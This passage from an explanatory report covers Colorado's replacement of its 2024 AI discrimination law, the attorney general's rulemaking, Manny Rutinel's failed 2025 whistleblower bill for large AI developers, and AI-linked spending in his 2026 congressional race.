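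The replacement law removes legal services from the list of consequential decisions. It also exempts most health-care providers and health insurers covered by the federal medical privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Chatbots are exempt if their makers prohibit customers from using them for consequential decisions and do not market them for that purpose. xAI could probably qualify Grok for this exemption, but it would have to stop promoting Grok for screening job applicants.

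### The rejected tenant under the new rules

The woman in Aurora is still covered because leasing a home is on the list of consequential decisions and a score that rejects everyone below a cutoff clearly affects the outcome.

The property company can meet its duty to notify her before she applies by putting a prominent link on the application page. After it rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the score's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to request more information, including the product's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data the product used. Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to tell her the data sources without being asked. It now needs to provide only what the developer has passed on.

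If she does ask, she can still find the other person's eviction record, have it corrected, and request a human review. The reviewer would have to look at evidence such as the court file instead of relying on the score. This is a remedy for a mistaken record, although after 30 days someone else may be living in the apartment.

The new law does much less about the possibility that the software scores disabled applicants lower as a group. The landlord no longer has to assess the software for discrimination, and the developer no longer has to report discrimination to the attorney general. The developer must disclose known risks to the landlord, but if it hasn't tested for this risk, it may have nothing to disclose. The woman can still sue under existing anti-discrimination law, but the companies may never create the evidence she would need.

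The change is smaller for landlords with fewer than 50 employees, because the 2024 Act had already excused many of them from risk programs and assessments. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the new law has no exemption based on size. Small landlords therefore still have most of the duties they would have had under the 2024 Act.

### The attorney general's rules

Much of the detail depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first formal draft, which also covered a separate new law on chatbots, to August 11, 2026. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, that draft specified what employers must tell rejected applicants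 and who could review a decision. The attorney general also asked the public to choose between two tests for whether a tool is regulated, a choice that could determine whether the law covers common recruiting software.

Weiser's office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Technology, banking and other business groups complained at the hearing that the rules conflicted with existing laws and gave them too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules the same day. The rules then only needed final adoption.

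Weiser's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules became final. The request has some merit, since companies cannot build a process around rules they have not seen. But the statute has been public since May, and its basic duties are not complicated.

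Companies may have less to fear than the comments imply. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems unlikely to pay for much investigation of landlords, lenders and employers across the state.

### Compromise or defeat

Supporters presented the law as a workable compromise. Coleman called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative also supported it. Fox, who had also served on Polis's group, said that all sides had made concessions. A hearing record from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) shows support from the American Civil Liberties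 Union of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition. These groups had reason to want strong protections, so their support is better evidence of a real compromise than the Chamber's. They may still have thought the law was inadequate and supported it because they feared getting nothing.

Rodriguez was much less pleased with his own bill. "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that," he said. He told a Senate committee that the 2024 Act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending, and joked that legislators could have "built us our own ballroom" with it. He was milder at the signing, where he described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

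He gave no figure for the spending, and the Act had other problems. Polis and Weiser had wanted it changed since 2024, and Rodriguez had himself proposed dropping the duty of care. Lobbying may well have helped create that opposition, but the Act had lost the support of the officials who were supposed to carry it out.

Rodriguez also said the bill responded to the Trump administration's decision to "go a different direction on regulating AI." Federal pressure probably made the stronger Act harder to defend, but it does not appear to have determined the replacement's contents. Polis's group published its draft in March, before xAI sued, and the main change afterward made the bill stricter for companies. California, Texas and Utah continued with their own AI rules despite the same executive order. The lawsuit mattered more in the old Act's last weeks, when Weiser's agreement removed the immediate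 threat of enforcement. Local opposition, which had been building since before Trump returned to office, better explains why Colorado gave up on the duty of care.

### State laws and the next Congress

The federal campaign continued after the repeal. In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new administration proposal specifically mentioned the ban.

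Rutinel's votes in Colorado do not show his position on federal preemption. He supported state regulation when no federal law existed to replace it, but so did Polis, who called for a national standard when he signed the 2024 Act.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of the main AI proposals in Congress in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI models, and none would override stronger state laws.

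A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 went further and would have prohibited states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of Colorado's new law would probably remain enforceable under that draft, because it regulates how landlords, employers and lenders use AI. The requirement that developers give their customers documentation would be easier to challenge. Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the Congress that Rutinel joins that day.

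## Rutinel's whistleblower bill and his 2026 race for Congress

In February 2025, two weeks after announcing his campaign for Congress, Rutinel introduced an AI bill that addressed a different danger than the 2024 Act did. House Bill 25-1212, which he sponsored with Matt Soper, a Republican from Delta, would have protected workers at the largest AI developers who reported that a model might endanger the public. The bill died that May without a vote of the full House, but it is the best evidence of Rutinel's views on catastrophic risks from AI.

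### How the bill worked

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Public Safety Protection from the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) covered any developer that had trained a foundation model using at least $100 million worth of computing. A committee amendment changed this to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in a year and at least $20 million on a single model. The amended bill would therefore have covered a company that trained five models at $30 million each in a year, which the original would have exempted.

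Once a company met the test, the law would apply to it for five years, according to TSS Colorado's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*. The sponsors wanted to keep the largest companies covered even if training became cheaper or a company finished building its models. They expected the bill to apply to about 10 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

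The bill protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who took information to the company itself, the attorney general or another appropriate authority. They needed reasonable cause to believe that the information showed one of three things:

- The developer was breaking a law on public safety or security.
- Its activities posed a substantial risk to public safety or security, even if they were legal.
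- It had made false or misleading statements about public safety or about how it managed such risks.

The second item went furthest beyond existing law. Colorado already protected workers who reported dangers inside their workplace, but not those who reported that their employer's product could hurt people elsewhere. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, told the House Judiciary Committee that because AI was so lightly regulated, a worker who saw something dangerous might have no illegal act to report.

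Suppose an engineer finds during testing that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and her manager decides to release it anyway. Under the bill, she could report this anonymously through a process the company had to provide. The company had to update her every month until it resolved the matter and keep the record for seven years. It also had to share her report with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, except any with a conflict of interest.

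She could also go straight to the attorney general. If the company fired her for it, she could sue to get her job back and collect her lost pay or $10,000, whichever was greater. A court could add punitive damages if she proved malice or reckless indifference by clear and convincing evidence, but not if the company showed it had tried in good faith to comply. If she won, the company would pay her lawyer. The 2024 Act had given individuals no such right to sue.

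The bill's protection did not cover workers who were punished for going to the press, or workers who knew their information was false. The bill also did not require companies to test their models for dangers, so workers at a developer that avoided looking for dangers would have had less to report.

### Why bioweapons need a different law

Rutinel told the committee that people could use AI to bypass security systems, run scams, launch autonomous cyberattacks on public infrastructure and create biological weapons. He wanted workers to be able to report "real safety threats emerging from their work" without retaliation, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

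These harms differ from discrimination in ways that explain the bill's design. The rejected tenant in Aurora is one identifiable person, and the 2024 Act could help her after the decision by giving her reasons, a correction and an appeal. These remedies would not help the victims of a biological attack, who would have had no dealings with the AI company. The evidence that could have prevented the attack might exist only in the company's internal tests, so it makes sense to protect the few people who see those tests before a release.

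The bill also applied to different companies than the 2024 Act did. Legislators had dropped general-purpose models from the Act, while the whistleblower bill covered only the biggest developers of such models. "Small businesses and startups are not affected at all," Rutinel said, which answered the complaint founders had made about the earlier law.

### Objections from both sides

Polis's administration opposed the bill. Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology testified that its definition of a foundation model could include many applications that "pose no conceivable threat to public safety." The definition was broad, but the bill's spending test would have excluded almost every company that met it. McReynolds also worried that the right to sue and the potentially large awards would lead companies to move AI jobs out of Colorado.

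That second concern is more reasonable, because AI developers can hire elsewhere. But a company that did not punish whistleblowers would have faced few costs beyond running a reporting system and notifying its staff. The bill would also probably have protected few of the workers who see the most dangerous test results, because the largest American developers are based mainly in California and Washington state.

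The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the state bankers' association, the Colorado Competitive Council and TechNet, a technology trade group, also testified against the bill. They objected to the lawsuits it allowed, including suits over failures as minor as a missed monthly update. The bill did let workers sue over any violation, but it allowed punitive damages only for a malicious or reckless employment practice, which a late update would rarely be. Business groups also asked legislators to wait for the task force on the 2024 Act. The task force had published its report a month earlier, but talks on revising the Act were continuing.

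Representative Yara Zokaie, a Democrat from Fort Collins, thought the bill did too little. The sponsors had offered an amendment that ruled out disclosing federally protected trade secrets and narrowed the definition of risk to what TSS Colorado described as a danger of death, bodily injury or property damage. Zokaie wanted the definition to include financial harm and privacy violations. The amendment passed 5 to 4.

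The sponsors' examples support her objection. Rutinel had mentioned scams and Soper had mentioned fraud, but the narrower definition would probably have excluded a model whose main danger was the theft of people's savings. It also would not have covered a discriminatory tenant score. Still, a narrow definition makes it clearer to workers and courts which reports qualify, and it may have been necessary to keep Republican support.

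On March 4, 2025, the committee approved the bill 7-3. Soper and six Democrats, including Zokaie, voted yes, while two Republicans and a Denver Democrat voted no. The House then repeatedly postponed debate on the bill, according to the official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On May 5, the day a Senate committee killed Rodriguez's attempt to revise the 2024 Act, the House postponed the whistleblower bill to May 9, two days after the session was due to end. This killed the bill without making members vote on it. Its prospects had already been poor because the governor opposed it and it had no Senate sponsor when Rutinel introduced it.

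### AI in the Democratic primary

Colorado's 8th District runs from Denver's northern suburbs to Greeley, and about 40% of its residents are Latino. Its Republican representative, Gabe Evans, won in 2024 by about 2,500 votes. By June 2026, the Democratic primary was between Rutinel and Shannon Bird, a former state representative who ran as a centrist. Rutinel ran on a populist economic message with the support of several unions, according to Roll Call's *Battleground House primary in Colorado poses test for Democratic voters* (2026).

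Bird and Rutinel differed more in their records on AI than in their campaign promises. Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* reported that Bird had opposed the 2024 Act, saying it went too far and would stifle innovation in Colorado. By the primary, however, a weaker law that Rutinel co-sponsored had replaced the Act.

The Colorado Sun asked both candidates in May 2026 whether Congress should pass a law regulating AI. Rutinel pointed to his work in Colorado, which he said protected the public and set "a reasonable floor that all businesses have to abide by." He argued that a common minimum stops careless companies from undercutting companies that spend more on "doing the right thing." This is a better economic argument than the one he made in 2024. But two weeks before Rutinel spoke of having "passed laws," Polis had signed the bill replacing the most important of them.

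Bird answered that AI could help fight disease and that America should lead in developing it. She said it must not hurt children, violate privacy or jeopardize jobs, but did not name a law she would support. Rutinel was not much more specific, though his record gives a better idea of what he might propose. During the campaign he also supported whistleblower protections and transparency rules for AI models.

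Rutinel told the Sun he wanted data centers to come with safeguards for public lands and water and no increase in electricity prices for other customers. Bird was more specific, saying she would require data centers to build their own energy infrastructure and recycle their cooling water, and would give nearby communities a say. Neither opposed data centers outright.

When a June debate turned to AI and data centers, Rutinel said Coloradans needed a representative who understood the technology and would "stand up to these artificial intelligence companies," according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

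AI was still a minor subject in the primary. Reuters' *Colorado progressive Rutinel wins Democratic primary to challenge Republican Gabe Evans* (2026) described a campaign focused heavily on immigration. The candidates clashed most sharply over Bird's committee vote against Rutinel's 2025 bill to limit cooperation with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

### Who paid for the campaign

Donors with ties to technology took much more interest in the race than its debates about AI would suggest. Axios counted $5.5 million in television ads for Rutinel or against Bird from outside groups with such ties. Among candidates nationwide, only Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, who both favored regulating AI, had received more support from AI interests.

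| Source of money | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, an AI safety group | $2 million | Latino Victory Fund, which spent $1 million for Rutinel and $1 million against Bird |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy | $2 million, through a nonprofit | Somos PAC, which spent $1.3 million for Rutinel and helped fund a group that spent $315,000 against Bird |
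| Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | About $977,000 | You Can Push Back, which supported Rutinel |
| Undisclosed donors | $1 million | Latino Victory Project, an affiliate of Latino Victory Fund |
| Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | $265,000 | Rutinel's own campaign |

Most of these groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Rutinel's campaign, which had a limit on each contribution, had raised $4.1 million by June 10, almost twice Bird's $2.2 million. Outside groups focused on electing women and on reproductive rights spent another $1.7 million for Bird.

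Public First Action, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards and supports candidates of both parties, has the strongest link to AI. Its co-founder Brad Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Larsen had also spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, so AI regulation probably mattered to him too. The Schmidts' motive is less clear. They gave to a Latino-led group, and they gave more than Axios found the group had spent on this race.

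The AI company Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million earlier in the year, and its employees contributed more than $160,000 of the staff donations to Rutinel. This complicates his promise to stand up to AI companies, although Anthropic is probably large enough that his whistleblower bill would have covered it. Anthropic could have given the money because it believes in regulation, because it wants rules that burden its competitors more, or both. Molly White, an independent researcher, told Michigan Public that the national fight over AI money mirrors the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

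Public First Action's main national opponent, Leading the Future, had more cash available. Technology executives and investors fund this super PAC, which favors lighter regulation. It had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

### The hidden $2 million

Voters could have learned about Larsen's support before the primary. A federal filing by You Can Push Back (2026) shows that his group had spent $949,259 to support Rutinel by early June.

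Voters could not have learned before the June 30 primary that Public First Action had given Latino Victory Fund $2 million. Latino Victory Fund disclosed its spending on advertisements, but it did not have to name the source of the money until a report due in July. Neither group announced the transfer before the primary, and Transformer revealed it the next day. The arrangement was legal. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign-finance rules, said it was relatively uncommon but fit a pattern of groups using reporting deadlines to hide where money comes from.

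Latino Victory Fund's advertisements on Google and Meta also gave voters no hint of the donor's interest. They dealt with immigration, prescription drug prices and voting rights, and do not appear to have focused on AI. In one Google advertisement, the fund accused Bird of voting for police cooperation with ICE and for raids on schools and hospitals.

Bird had voted against the ICE bill in committee, but the advertisement left out her explanation. In a televised debate on June 8, she said she objected to a provision that could have fined frontline workers up to $50,000 when their bosses broke the law, according to The Denver Gazette's *Sparks fly in debate between Democrats in Colorado’s 8th CD primary*. She said she would have supported the bill on the House floor but missed that vote because of a family medical emergency.

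Public First Action's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the gift and said that Latino Victory Fund "decided which advertisements to run." That may be true, and Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, long before its advertisements began in June. But in that reply he did not explain why a group that campaigns for AI transparency kept quiet about its role. One possible reason is that House Majority PAC, the main super PAC of House Democrats, had reportedly discouraged leading AI groups from spending in this race.

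Bird criticized all the technology money, telling Axios, "Our district isn't for sale." The secrecy strengthens her complaint, since voters could not weigh the motives of donors they could not identify. But there is no evidence that Rutinel changed his views for money. He sponsored both of his AI bills before any of this spending. His campaign did not respond to questions from Axios or Transformer about the donations.

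Transformer also reported that both Rutinel and Public First Action had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose priorities include AI safety and animal welfare. It cited Rutinel's long record on animal welfare and a January post on the movement's online forum that recommended supporting him because of it. The post shows that some effective altruists liked his work on farmed animals, but it is weak evidence of where his views on AI came from. Rutinel distanced himself from some of that past in the June 8 debate, when he said he was no longer vegan and praised Colorado ranchers' products.

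Rutinel won the primary easily. He led Bird 60.6% to 34.6% with 82% of the vote counted when the Associated Press called the race (Downs, 2026, *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary for Colorado House seat*). The outside money may have widened his lead, but prediction markets had favored him since December. Bores, who also had heavy support from AI safety donors, lost his primary.

### The race against Evans

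Much larger partisan groups dominated the general election. Colorado Newsline's *Millions from Musk, Super-PACS in Colorado 8th District Race* (2026) reported that super PACs had spent more than $10 million for Evans and $8.6 million for Rutinel by October 20. House Majority PAC provided half of Rutinel's total. None of the groups Newsline named specialized in AI policy, though some received money from nonprofits that hide their donors.

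Elon Musk, whose company xAI had sued to block the 2024 Act, supported Evans through his America PAC, which spent $344,000 on the race. He also gave $20 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the largest spender for Evans. That fund supports House Republicans across the country, so Musk's donations are weak evidence that he was trying to punish Rutinel for the AI law.

Rutinel resigned from the state House in September to campaign. He defeated Evans on November 3, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Manny Rutinel flips competitive Colorado 8th District* (2026). At a May debate covered by The Colorado Sun (2026), he had said he wanted to serve on the House Oversight Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. A seat on Energy and Commerce would give him a direct role in AI legislation, but first-term members seldom get one.
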